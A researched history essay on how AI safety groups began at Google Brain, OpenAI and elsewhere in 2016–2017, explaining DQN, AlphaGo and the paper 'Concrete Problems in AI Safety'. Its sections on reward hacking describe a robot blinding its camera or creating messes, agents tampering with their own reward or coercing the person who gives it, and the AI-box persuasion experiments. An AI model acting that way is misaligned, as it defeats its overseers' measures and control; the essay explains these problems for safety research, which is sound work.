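# How machine-learning safety groups began at DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Brain and Berkeley, 2016 to 2017

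## What were DQN and AlphaGo, and who worked on AI safety before 2016?

AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from doing unintended harm, including both today's systems and far more capable ones that nobody has yet built. One part of it, value alignment, is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually want. Before 2016 a handful of people worked on these problems for a living, mostly at two small institutes and mostly with arguments and mathematics rather than by running programs. In 2016 and 2017 researchers who built modern learning systems took up the subject too, and for some of them it became a job. They worked at DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought in 2014; at OpenAI, a laboratory that opened in San Francisco at the end of 2015; at Google Brain, Google's own deep learning research team; and at the new Center for Human-Compatible AI at the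 University of California, Berkeley. It is uncertain whether the people working on safety at Google Brain ever formed a standing team.

Two DeepMind programs came shortly before the safety groups. DQN learned to play Atari video games from the screen image, and AlphaGo beat one of the strongest Go players in the world. The timing suggests that the programs may have led to the groups. Judging whether they did requires knowing what the programs did and when outsiders could first learn about them, and deciding what counts as the start of a research group, for which there are at least four candidates.

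### Learning to play an Atari game

In Breakout, a game for the Atari 2600 console, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, scoring points for each brick broken. A programmer could write a Breakout player by hand, with rules such as "if the ball is to the left of the paddle, move left". In machine learning, the programmer instead writes a procedure that uses data to adjust a program step by step until it does the task well.

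Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The first layer takes the raw input, here the brightness of each pixel, and each later layer takes the output of the layer before it. A feature is anything in the input that helps with the task, such as the position of the ball. Deep networks learn their own features from data, whereas the designers of earlier Atari programs supplied many features themselves. Some designers treated each of the console's 128 colours as a separate channel, which in many games comes close to labelling the objects on the screen.

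In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that acts) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In the more common kind of machine learning, people supply the right answer for every training example. A Breakout agent receives only points, and nobody tells it which way it should have moved. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues point out in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) that the reward can come thousands of time-steps after the move that earned it.

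The reward function is the rule that scores the agent's behaviour, and it defines the agent's only goal. For Breakout, the obvious rule is the change in the game score since the last step. If the rule leaves out something the designers care about, training will not add it. Atari games had already produced a small case of this by 2013. Mnih and colleagues mention earlier programs, which other researchers had evolved separately for each game, that exploited design flaws in several of the games. Such a program can earn a high score without playing the game as intended. Much of the safety research of 2016 and 2017 concerned this gap between the rule people write and the behaviour they want.

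### DQN

DQN, short for deep Q-network, estimates how many points each available move will bring over the rest of the game if the player plays as well as possible afterwards. Researchers write this quantity as $Q(s,a)$, where $s$ is the situation and $a$ is the action. If the estimates are good, the program can play well by making the move with the highest value.

The difficulty lies in learning the estimates when the game never reveals the true ones. Mnih and colleagues used a condition that the true values must satisfy, the Bellman equation:

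$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward that follows the move, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later points count less than immediate ones. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over any randomness in the game. So the value of a move is the points it brings immediately plus the discounted value of the best next move.

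As an example with invented numbers, suppose the network estimates the value of moving left in some Breakout position at 2. The agent moves left, the ball breaks a brick, and the reward is 1. In the new position, the network's highest estimate for any move is 3. With a discount of 0.9, the target for the old estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. The old estimate was 1.7 below the target, so training adjusts the weights to raise it slightly. Over millions of such updates, the estimates for earlier moves come to reflect the points those moves lead to much later.

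The input is cruder than what a human player sees. The program turns each frame to greyscale, then shrinks and crops it to 84 by 84 pixels. It gives the network the last four frames together, because a single frame does not show where the ball is heading. The network returns one number for each possible move, and a game has between 4 and 18 possible moves. At the start of training, the agent moves entirely at random. The share of random moves falls to one in ten over the first million of ten million training frames.

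This way of learning had a poor reputation. In the early 1990s TD-Gammon, a backgammon program with a small neural network, had learned to play at a superhuman level by playing against itself, but attempts to repeat the feat in chess, Go and checkers had gone less well. Researchers had also shown that the estimates in Q-learning with a neural network could diverge instead of settling, and most of the field had turned to simpler linear methods. One cause is that the network's own estimates help set its training targets. Another is that successive frames of a game look almost alike, so the network sees long runs of similar examples. Mnih and colleagues addressed the second problem with experience replay, a technique from 1993. The program stores the last million frames of play and trains on small random samples of them, which breaks up the runs and averages the training over many past versions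 of the agent's behaviour. They reported no divergence in any of their experiments, though they had no proof that the method must converge.

The 2013 preprint covered seven games: Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. DQN used the same network design and learning algorithm for all of them. It beat all earlier methods on every game except Space Invaders, and beat an expert human on three. In Breakout it averaged 168 points, against 31 for the human and 1.2 for random play. It scored far below the human in games that require long-term planning, averaging 1,705 against 28,010 in Seaquest and 1,952 against 18,900 in Q\*bert. The human figures are medians after about two hours' practice on each game, so the "expert" was a skilled video game player but perhaps not a specialist in each game. During training, Mnih and colleagues counted every gain as 1 and every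 loss as −1. This made learning easier across games with very different scoring, but they acknowledged that the agent could then no longer tell a large reward from a small one.

The second version of the work came out in *Nature* and covered 49 games. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, DeepMind's announcement of the paper, reported that DQN outperformed previous machine learning methods on 43 of them and reached more than 75 per cent of a professional human tester's level on more than half. The scale sets random play at 0 and the tester at 100. On that scale the 2013 averages would come to about 560 per cent of the human level for Breakout and about 6 per cent for Seaquest, which suggests how uneven the program's abilities were. Kumaran and Hassabis also described how DQN learned in Breakout to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball broke the bricks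 from behind. The reward function did not include anything about tunnels. When the researchers switched off experience replay, performance fell severely.

DQN therefore has two dates, fourteen months apart. Hugging Face, a site that hosts machine learning models and lists papers, dates the preprint *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* to 19 December 2013. Timelines' *Timeline of DeepMind*, a wiki chronology, also gives December 2013, but not the day. For the *Nature* paper, Kumaran and Hassabis cite the issue of 26 February 2015, and they posted their announcement the day before. Specialists could read about DQN once the preprint was out, but many other people first heard of it in 2015.

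This history could also start in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton succeeded with AlexNet, a deep network that classified photographs from the ImageNet collection. Mnih and colleagues were motivated by such breakthroughs in computer vision, and *Learning to Play* (2026) places DQN one year after AlexNet.

### AlphaGo

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The rules are simple, but there are too many possible games for any computer to try every line of play to the end, and it is hard to tell from the middle of a game who is winning. Go is in one way a harder reinforcement learning problem than Breakout because, as Dean (2026) notes in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, the only reward is the win or loss at the end.

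*AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) explains how DeepMind's program got round this with two deep networks and a search. The policy network proposes moves. DeepMind first trained it on 30 million moves from games between human experts, until it could predict the human's move 57 per cent of the time; the previous record was 44 per cent. DeepMind then had versions of the network play thousands of games against each other, and used reinforcement learning to train it to win rather than to imitate. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, and it learned from the self-play games.

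To choose a move, AlphaGo combines the two networks with a Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible continuations from the current position. The policy network limits the search to moves that seem promising, and the value network lets the program judge a position without following it to the end of the game. AlphaGo then makes the move that did best in these simulations. It examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue, the IBM program that defeated the world chess champion in 1997.

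DeepMind's own descriptions differ slightly on how strong AlphaGo's neural networks were without search. Silver and Hassabis wrote that the policy network alone could defeat the best existing Go programs. The abstract of *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2016) more cautiously puts the networks at the level of those programs. With search, AlphaGo won 499 of 500 games (99.8 per cent) against other programs.

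After these games against programs, DeepMind invited a stronger opponent, the professional player and European champion Fan Hui, to its London office. AlphaGo beat him 5–0 in private between 5 and 9 October 2015. DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016, the week the *Nature* paper appeared. Experts had thought such a victory was at least ten years away.

AlphaGo became famous for its match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had been the world's leading player for a decade. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, reported on the games as they were played, on 9, 10, 12, 13 and 15 March 2016. AlphaGo won the first three games, which decided the match. Lee won the fourth after playing a brilliant move 78, which AlphaGo followed with a mistake. The fifth was close until near the end, but Lee resigned after 280 moves, and AlphaGo won the match 4–1. Commentators agreed almost unanimously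 that no human would have chosen AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game. DeepMind's engineers later found that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000.

Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, remarks that AlphaGo consisted of fairly standard pieces, most of them familiar to her students. The match shocked the public, but a researcher who had followed DQN and read the January paper would have learned less from it, except about how far the known methods could go. People inside DeepMind had the most notice, because they knew about the Fan Hui result more than three months before anyone outside was supposed to.

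### Who worked on AI safety before 2016

The older of the two main institutes is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*, a secondary source. It first aimed to build a "Friendly" AI, one that would improve itself and remain well disposed towards people. Its purpose later moved towards reducing the risk that somebody else would build an unfriendly one, and it took its present name in 2013. The other is the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which the same source dates to 2005.

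These people mostly produced arguments. In 2003 Bostrom described an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, which it pursues at humanity's expense. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist outside both institutes, argued in 2008 that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would try to preserve itself and acquire resources. Yudkowsky ran experiments in 2002 and 2005, but they involved no actual AI. He played an AI confined to a box and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to let it out, succeeding in the first three trials. Around 2014 the emphasis moved towards technical research, and an online forum opened for mathematical work on idealised agents, but this work was still theoretical. In 2014 and 2015 Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and an open letter on AI brought the subject to a much wider audience.

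The timing may help explain the preference for theory, though this is an inference. The systems that worried these authors did not exist, and until 2013 little even faintly resembled them. When DQN appeared, an agent that could learn many different games from raw images was new. Before then, anyone who wanted to run experiments on how an agent might go wrong in pursuit of its reward had mostly small hand-made problems to use. Training and temperament probably played a part too. Bostrom is a philosopher, and MIRI's questions were about the logic of ideal reasoners, so video games would not have helped to answer them.

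### Four dates for one beginning

The start of safety research at a company or university can be dated in at least four ways. One is by the first paper, meaning the first technical safety paper by the organisation's own staff. Another is by the first hire, when the first person whose main job is safety research starts work. A third is by the standing group, which exists once two or more people in the organisation have safety research as their main job at the same time. A fourth is by the public announcement, when a safety group or centre is first named in public.

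Take an invented laboratory, Larkfield, which makes household robots.

| Month | What happens at Larkfield | Kind of date |
|---|---|---|
| March, year 1 | Two engineers publish a paper on a cleaning robot that knocks over vases because its reward counts only dirt. Both go back to their usual work. | First paper |
| September, year 1 | Larkfield takes on a researcher to work full time on such problems. | First hire |
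| April, year 2 | One of the two engineers joins her full time. | Standing group |
| October, year 2 | Larkfield's website mentions its "safety team". | Public announcement |

The first and last of these four dates are nineteen months apart. If a famous robot had made the news in the December before year 1, Larkfield's safety research would have begun either three or twenty-two months later, and both figures would be correct. Someone who believes the robot prompted the research is likely to pick the paper. The order of the dates can also change. A university centre may announce itself when its grant comes through and only then start hiring, which makes the announcement the earliest of the four.

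The four are also recorded differently. A paper carries its own date. A first hire may appear only in someone's CV, often with just the year, and the start of a standing group usually has to be inferred from two people's starting dates. Announcements are easy to find but can come long after the work began, and chronologies rely on them. Timelines, for example, when it lacks an exact launch date for an organisation, uses an approximate one based on website history or other public statements. Its list for DeepMind includes a safety paper in June 2016 but doesn't mention a safety team until June 2017. The gap may reflect a delay in forming the team or only a delay in reporting it.

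## What did Google Brain researchers do in 2016, and did they form a safety team?

Google Brain has a firm date for its first safety paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but may have none of the other three kinds of founding date. OpenAI announced the paper on 21 June 2016 in *Concrete AI safety problems*, calling it "today's paper" and crediting Google Brain researchers with leading the work. Olah (2016) announced it for Google in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a post dated 22 June. The earlier date is better because OpenAI linked to the paper on the 21st.

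The paper's origins and its authors' later careers make it doubtful that Google Brain had a safety team.

### How the paper came about

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) has six authors. It lists Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané at Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford University, Paul Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley, and John Schulman at OpenAI. Christiano did a minority of his work on the paper as a contractor, partly at OpenAI.

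Amodei explained his reasons that summer in a conversation with Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, released it on 31 August on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on large-scale risks from technology. (The transcript seems to place Christiano at Stanford and Steinhardt at OpenAI, but the error probably lies in the transcriber's commas. Amodei was naming each institution before its researcher.)

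Before Google, Amodei had worked at Baidu, the Chinese search company. He had noticed that a speech recogniser could be almost as good as a human on clean recordings of unaccented American speakers and then perform terribly on accented or noisy speech. He saw a worse case at Google, whose photo service had labelled pictures of people of colour as gorillas about a year before the interview. The classifier had no information that this mistake was more offensive than any other. He then became interested in reinforcement learning, which engineers were starting to use on physical equipment. Google had recently announced that it was using the technique to control power in its data centres, and he thought that controlling physical things directly made mishaps more likely, most of them mundane.

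When he looked for earlier research on such failures, he found a fair amount, but it was scattered. Papers on one kind of failure rarely referred to papers on another, many dealt with a single application, and much of the work predated the advances of the previous three or four years. He also knew the writings of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI far more capable than people and found them thought-provoking, but he wanted to study systems that engineers were already building or would build within a few years. So he set out to write a combined review and research agenda.

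The founders of Anthropic, the AI company that Amodei and Olah later helped to start, gave a less tidy account in *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation from 2023 or later. Amodei recalls that he was putting off another project when he and Olah decided to write down the open problems in AI safety. People usually discussed the subject in abstruse terms, and they wanted to connect it to the machine learning of the time. The transcript does not label its speakers, but the man who continues the story is almost certainly Olah, since Amodei has just said that Chris knows it. He calls the paper "almost a kind of political project". Many researchers did not take safety seriously, so the plan was to collect problems that people would accept as reasonable, many of them already in the literature, and to find credible co-authors at several institutions. He talked to 20 researchers at Brain to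 build support for publishing.

Another founder, a former physicist, remembers how nervous AI researchers were. He thought that they were still affected by the "AI winter", when the field had promised too much and lost its funding, and that they avoided ambitious claims. Worrying about safety meant believing that AI could become powerful, which sounded like an ambitious claim.

These recollections date from at least seven years later, but the paper's acknowledgements are consistent with them. Amodei and colleagues thank 29 people by name, including Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind; Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman of OpenAI; and Jeff Dean, who led Google Brain. They also thank the Brain team for "encouraging us to publish this work".

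### What the authors wanted

Olah wrote in his announcement that most earlier discussion of AI risk had been hypothetical and speculative, and that it was essential to "ground concerns in real machine learning research". The paper therefore covers accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Amodei and colleagues supported work on privacy, security, fairness and the economic effects of AI, but left those subjects to others. They also avoided superintelligence, arguing that one could discuss accidents productively without it and that extreme scenarios tended to lead to imprecise discussion.

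"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that safety problems were becoming more important. Reinforcement learning agents interact with their surroundings more closely than a program that labels photographs. Agents and their environments were also becoming more complex, which gives an agent more things to damage and more ways to exploit a badly written goal. And people were giving AI systems direct control, where earlier systems had only made recommendations that a person could ignore. The introduction mentions recent progress in video games, Go, computer vision and self-driving vehicles.

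Many of the ideas in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" were older. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute had written about "reduced impact" in 2012, and theorists had already described agents that tamper with their own reward. Informal essays by Christiano and Steinhardt inspired parts of the paper, and a Future of Life Institute grant supported Christiano's work. Amodei and colleagues described the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work as more philosophical than their own and noted that it had paid little attention to modern machine learning. Their contribution was to turn such worries into problems that a machine learning researcher could start on with ordinary tools.

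### Five ways for a cleaning robot to go wrong

Amodei and colleagues use a fictional office-cleaning robot as the paper's running example and sort its possible accidents by where the design failed. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, which leads to side effects and reward hacking. The designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often (scalable oversight). Or the objective may be right, but the robot may still cause harm because of how it learns, either by trying something dangerous while it learns (safe exploration) or by later meeting conditions that its training did not cover (distributional shift).

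#### Side effects

Suppose the robot must move a box across a room and a vase of water stands in the way. If the reward function depends only on moving the box, the robot will knock over the vase to save even a moment. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but an office contains thousands of other things the robot could damage, including electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list them all.

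One proposed remedy is a general penalty for changing the environment, which the paper calls an impact regulariser. If $R$ is the reward for the task, $s_0$ the state of the room at the start and $s_i$ its present state, the robot would try to maximise something like

$$R - \lambda\, d(s_i, s_0)$$

where $d$ measures how different the two states are and $\lambda$ sets how much the difference matters. Take some invented numbers. Moving the box earns 10 points, and each second costs 1. The route through the vase takes 3 seconds and the route around it takes 5, so without a penalty the robot scores 7 for breaking the vase and 5 for sparing it. If the penalty for a broken vase comes to 4 points, the direct route is worth only 3, and the robot goes around.

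Amodei and colleagues point out that this simple version penalises every departure from the starting state, whoever causes it. If someone carries a chair out of the room, the robot can raise its score by fetching it back. A better comparison is with the room as it would have been if the robot had done nothing, but "nothing" is hard to define. A robot that suddenly stops moving while holding a heavy box can do harm. The measure $d$ is also hard to define, because a spinning fan can count as unchanging or constantly changing, depending on how the designer describes the room.

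They considered several alternatives. The robot could learn the penalty from many different tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Or the designer could penalise influence itself, so that the robot would avoid carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no use for the water there. An existing measure called empowerment expresses, in bits, how much control an agent has over its future situation. But a button that cuts power to a million homes can only be pressed or not pressed, so it counts as a single bit.

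They suggested an experiment in a small simulated world where an agent moves a block among obstacles such as vases. The reward would not depend on the obstacles, and their layout would change in every episode so that the agent could not memorise a safe path. The experiment would succeed if an agent with an impact penalty learned to leave the obstacles alone in layouts it had never seen. The next step would be to try a real environment.

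#### Reward hacking

A cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can get a perfect score by disabling its camera. If it is rewarded for each mess it cleans up, it can make messes to clean up. If a designer notices that the robot uses more bleach on days when it cleans more, and rewards bleach use as a convenient measure of cleaning, the robot can pour the bleach down the drain. The last case is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target.

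These cases are invented, but the paper also cites a real one. Researchers had used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by random variation and selection, to design a circuit that would keep time. The winning design was a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby computer. The Atari exploits that Mnih and colleagues mentioned are similar.

Better rewards are hard to write because the robot has only its sensors and never observes the cleanliness of the office directly. In principle, some rule based on the robot's observations and actions always gives the same result as rewarding true cleanliness, but that rule is often far too complicated to use. Even a well-written reward must exist somewhere physically, in a sensor or a chip, and an agent with enough freedom of action could interfere with it. If a person gives the reward, the agent has an incentive to manipulate or coerce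 that person.

The paper lists ten possible countermeasures, including an adversarial reward function. An ordinary reward function is a fixed rule that the agent can probe for weaknesses throughout training. Amodei and colleagues suggested replacing it with a second learning program that looks for situations the robot scores highly but a human would score low. In the office, this program might find the case in which the robot reports a spotless floor because its camera is off, and a person would then mark that case as bad. However, the checking program must be, in some sense, more powerful than the robot. Simpler measures help less. Capping the reward would prevent wild strategies that aim for enormous scores, but a robot could still reach the cap by blinding itself.

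The proposed test builds on the "delusion box", a device from earlier theoretical work that lets a simulated agent alter its own perceptions. Standard agents use it to make their reward appear high, then ignore the outside world. Researchers could attach such a box to any reinforcement learning task or, better, build simulated worlds where agents can naturally alter what they perceive, for example by changing the light around them. They could then look for training methods that keep the agent working on the real task.

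#### Scalable oversight

The robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone. It could ask everyone in the office about every object, but Amodei told Baum that he might as well clean the place himself then. The designer therefore uses signals that are easy to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot can exploit these in the ways just described. If it sweeps dirt under a rug, no dirt is visible, but the room would fail a proper inspection.

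For this problem, the paper proposes semi-supervised reinforcement learning, an idea from one of the informal essays. The agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes, though the researchers judge it on all of them. It has to learn what predicts the reward and use those predictions in the remaining episodes. The cleaning robot might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" closely matches a detailed inspection, and that checking for visible dirt takes even less effort and usually works. In the more interesting version, the agent also chooses which episodes to ask about, so it can use the human's time where it learns most.

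"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes a more precise experiment for scalable oversight than for its other four problems. An agent learns a standard task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, but sees the reward in only a random 10 per cent of episodes. The test is whether it learns nearly as quickly as it would with the reward in every episode. Amodei and colleagues expected this to work because the reward in such tasks is very simple. They proposed Atari games as the next test, where an agent might learn to play from a handful of answers to questions like "how many points did I get" when that enemy ship blew up. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind did something close to this when they trained agents on human comparisons of the agents' behaviour.

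#### Safe exploration

A learning agent has to try actions whose results it cannot predict. DQN's random early moves in Breakout did no harm, because the worst outcome was a lost game. A cleaning robot that experiments with mopping in the same way may put a wet mop into an electrical socket.

Engineers often deal with this by writing the exceptions in by hand. A robot helicopter may have a rule that makes it climb whenever it gets too near the ground, whatever its learning program recommends. That works when there are few dangers and the designers know them all, but nobody can list every danger for an agent that runs a power grid.

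A more general remedy is to limit exploration to a region where the system can recover from even the worst action. A small drone high above the ground can try almost anything, because a person or a backup program has time to rescue it. With a model of how the drone moves, the designer can also check in advance whether an action would take it out of the safe region. Safe exploration was probably the most studied of the five problems, and Amodei and colleagues mainly summarised existing research, but several of the methods still needed testing with deep networks.

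They recommended a set of toy environments with different kinds of hidden danger, which other researchers could use as a benchmark. The dangers would need enough of a pattern for a careful agent to anticipate them, but enough variety that an agent could not pass by learning the quirks of one environment.

#### Distributional shift

A robot that learned to clean factory floors may use the same harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office dog with soap. Learning systems often remain highly confident in conditions they have never met, as Amodei had seen with speech recognisers, so nobody is warned of the error. The paper therefore aims for systems that often perform well in new conditions and recognise when they do not.

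The statistics for one remedy are simple. Let $p_0(x)$ be how often situation $x$ occurred in training, and $p^*(x)$ how often it occurs in the new job. The designer can give each training example the weight

$$\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

so that situations common in the new job count for more. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 per cent of the robot's training took place in factories and 10 per cent in offices, and that it makes mistakes 2 per cent of the time in factories and 20 per cent of the time in offices. Its average error in training is 3.8 per cent, which looks good. If the new job reverses the shares, each factory example gets a weight of 1/9 and each office example a weight of 9. The weighted error is 18.2 per cent, which is what the customer will actually experience. The designer can retrain the robot with the same weights.

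If the training contained few offices, the method's weights become huge and its estimate unreliable, and if it contained none, the method cannot work at all. The method also assumes that the right answer for a given situation is the same in both places. That assumption fails if the robot sees only the stain and not the building, because the same stain needs solvent in a factory and something gentler in an office. Testing the assumption requires labelled examples from the new job, which are usually missing.

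The suggested experiment was to train a speech recogniser on a standard collection of recordings and then test it on noisy and accented speech. The aim was good calibration, meaning that when the system reported 90 per cent confidence, it would be right about 90 per cent of the time. A recogniser could make many errors and still pass if its reported confidence was correspondingly low.

### How people received it

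The paper reports no experiments. Amodei told Baum that it was an agenda and that he and his co-authors meant to follow it with papers on real systems. Its reception therefore depended on whether other researchers thought the problems were worth working on.

The first reactions to the paper were warm. On 22 June, the Future of Life Institute welcomed it in *New AI Safety Research Agenda* (2016) as part of a trend, following a recent paper on interrupting learning agents by researchers at DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute. The next day, eWeek also linked the two papers in *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems*, describing the earlier project as a "kill switch for rogue AI systems". Amodei was surprised by how well the press had understood the paper, and he remembered headlines about Google getting practical. He also quoted the computer scientist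 Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries about AI, as telling a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions".

Most of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the paper. The Future of Life Institute had funded Christiano, and Amodei was describing the reception of his own work. When Baum asked whether any AI researcher had objected to safety research as such, Amodei could not think of one. But few people will tell an author directly that his subject is a waste of time, and Olah's recollection that many in the field did not take safety seriously suggests that researchers were less receptive than Amodei's answer implies. Baum suspected that indifference was the bigger problem. When he raised social questions as an engineering student, his colleagues listened politely and went back to work. Amodei replied that he did not mind if most researchers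 specialised in something else, as long as enough of them worked on safety. He thought that too few had been doing so a year earlier.

People who worried about far more capable AI had reason to find the paper too modest, since it dealt with robots and mops. Amodei saw the difference as one of tactics. He believed that side effects and reward hacking in an extremely powerful system were how the disasters Bostrom described would come about. He preferred to work on versions that researchers could already test, because tests show which part of a suspected problem is real and can guide the next attempt. This is a reasonable case for experiments, but it leaves open whether a solution that works on a weak system would also work on a strong one. The paper itself gives a reason for doubt. It discusses trip wires, which are deliberate weaknesses that reveal when an agent tries to cheat, and Amodei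 and colleagues conceded that a capable enough agent might recognise the trap and cheat elsewhere.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that a few causes, such as incomplete observation and measures that fail when heavily optimized, keep producing bad reward functions across very different projects, so a general method could save each designer from rediscovering them. This answers the objection, which a practical engineer might raise, that a bad reward function is just its designer's mistake and the cure is more care. The evolved radio and the Atari exploits support the claim that the same causes recur, but in 2016 nobody had yet shown that a general method exists.

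Baum raised a smaller doubt, that it seemed easy enough to teach a machine to tell the wrappers from the phones. Amodei agreed that the office robot would probably manage, and said he meant the example as a parable. A concert ticket is valuable the day before the concert and rubbish the day after, and human preferences are full of distinctions like that.

In the Anthropic conversation, a speaker who is probably Olah, a coauthor of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", says that the paper's list has not held up well and that these were not really the right problems. He thinks the paper mattered because it helped build consensus that the subject was real. Another founder remembers it as the first mainstream AI safety paper.

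### Did Google Brain have a safety team?

Three Brain researchers co-wrote a safety paper in June 2016. That was enough people for a standing group, but safety was probably not their main job, judging by what Amodei and Olah later recalled. Amodei said he wrote the paper to avoid another project. Olah said he had to canvass 20 colleagues before publishing, which a member of an established safety team probably wouldn't have needed to do.

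Amodei left Brain within ten weeks of the paper's release. On 31 August Conn introduced him as someone who had recently moved to OpenAI. He intended to continue the research there and keep collaborating with Google. The safety team that the Anthropic founders say he started was the one at OpenAI.

Olah stayed longer. He worked on interpretability, the attempt to find out what a neural network has learned and how it reaches its answers. The podcast 80,000 Hours credits him with helping to create DeepDream at Brain, a set of images that exaggerate the patterns a network detects. In March 2017 Google Brain joined OpenAI, DeepMind and others in launching Distill, an online journal for clear explanations of machine learning, which Olah helped to found and edit. Sources differ on whether interpretability counts as safety research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists transparency as a related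 topic, outside its five problems. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, the two Anthropic founders later included an interpretability project at OpenAI among their examples of safety research they had done together in earlier jobs. On that broader view, Olah was doing safety research at Brain throughout 2017, but the work of one researcher and his collaborators would not show that Brain had organised a safety group.

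Jeff Dean (2017), who is not the Cornell Dean who wrote about AlphaGo, reviewed the whole team's 2016 work in *The Google Brain Team*. The section headed "AI Safety and Fairness" is one paragraph long. Under safety he listed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he described as a collaboration between institutions, and work on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a trained system reveals very little about any one person in its training data. The rest of the paragraph covers fairness, including a method for adjusting a predictor so that it does not discriminate in one particular sense, with credit scores as the example. He mentioned no safety team and no plans for one.

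Google's review of 2017 no longer had a section on AI safety, and neither of its two parts mentioned a safety team. The first part (Google, 2018) described privacy and security as major research interests of the Brain team. That section covered work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail, including some that worked in the physical world. Interpretability and Distill had their own section. The second part (Google, 2018) covered fairness and introduced People + AI Research, an initiative that Brain started with others at Google on how people interact with AI systems.

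Google Brain's reviews of 2016 and 2017 don't mention a safety team. This suggests there wasn't one, because the reviews were long and named smaller projects. The 2016 review describes Magenta, a project on machine-made music and art, and both describe the Brain Residency, a training scheme that took 27 people in its first year. A safety team would have been an obvious thing to include, especially in the 2016 review, where Jeff Dean wrote a paragraph about safety. He also said in a Reddit question session that he did not fear an "AI apocalypse" but did have concerns about "AI safety and policy", according to *Why AI needs diversity* in Information Age.

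None of the announcements, interviews and reviews from 2016 to the end of 2017 mentions a safety team at Google Brain, though a few people may still have met regularly and thought of themselves as a group. The reviews name hardly any individual researchers, so they don't show what Mané worked on after the paper. The review of 2017 describes a culture in which researchers chose the problems they considered most important, which suggests how safety research could go on without a team. Three colleagues could write a safety paper, and afterwards one could leave and another return to interpretability, without anyone having founded or closed a team. With no founding date for a team at Brain, the intervals from DQN and AlphaGo can be measured only to the first paper, on 21 June 2016.

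Olah later moved to OpenAI, and he and Amodei were among the founders of Anthropic. Some Brain researchers kept studying robustness and interpretability with long-term safety in mind, but were not part of a safety team. In April 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, which had run a safety team for years, to form Google DeepMind.

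## Who worked on safety at OpenAI in its first two years?

OpenAI's founders had talked about safety since the middle of 2015, before the organisation had a name, but nobody there seems to have worked mainly on it until Dario Amodei arrived from Google Brain in July 2016. OpenAI's safety team had two members in January 2017 and still only two in July, when the whole staff numbered about 55.

### Safety in the founders' plans

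Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's founding comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, who had chaired OpenAI jointly with Sam Altman, accused Altman and others of betraying its non-profit mission. The case made many of the founders' emails public, and an online reader compiled them, along with emails that OpenAI had released itself, in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

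On 25 May 2015 Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity was almost certainly going to develop AI and that it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". On 24 June he proposed starting with seven to ten people and added that "safety should be a first-class requirement". Musk agreed with all of it. In a November email that OpenAI has since published, Altman suggested a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. Musk replied about other matters, mainly Y Combinator's role and the form of pay, so the exchange doesn't show whether the rule ever took effect.

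In these emails, safety mostly meant keeping one company from controlling the technology. Altman thought a "distributed version of the future" seemed the safest. In March 2016 a fact-checker for the magazine Wired asked Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, whether the organisation believed in putting AI into as many hands as possible. Brockman drafted an answer saying that many agents of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check, though he would not claim to have all the answers. This theory concerns the distribution of power, and a laboratory could follow it without employing anyone to study how a machine comes to pursue the wrong goal.

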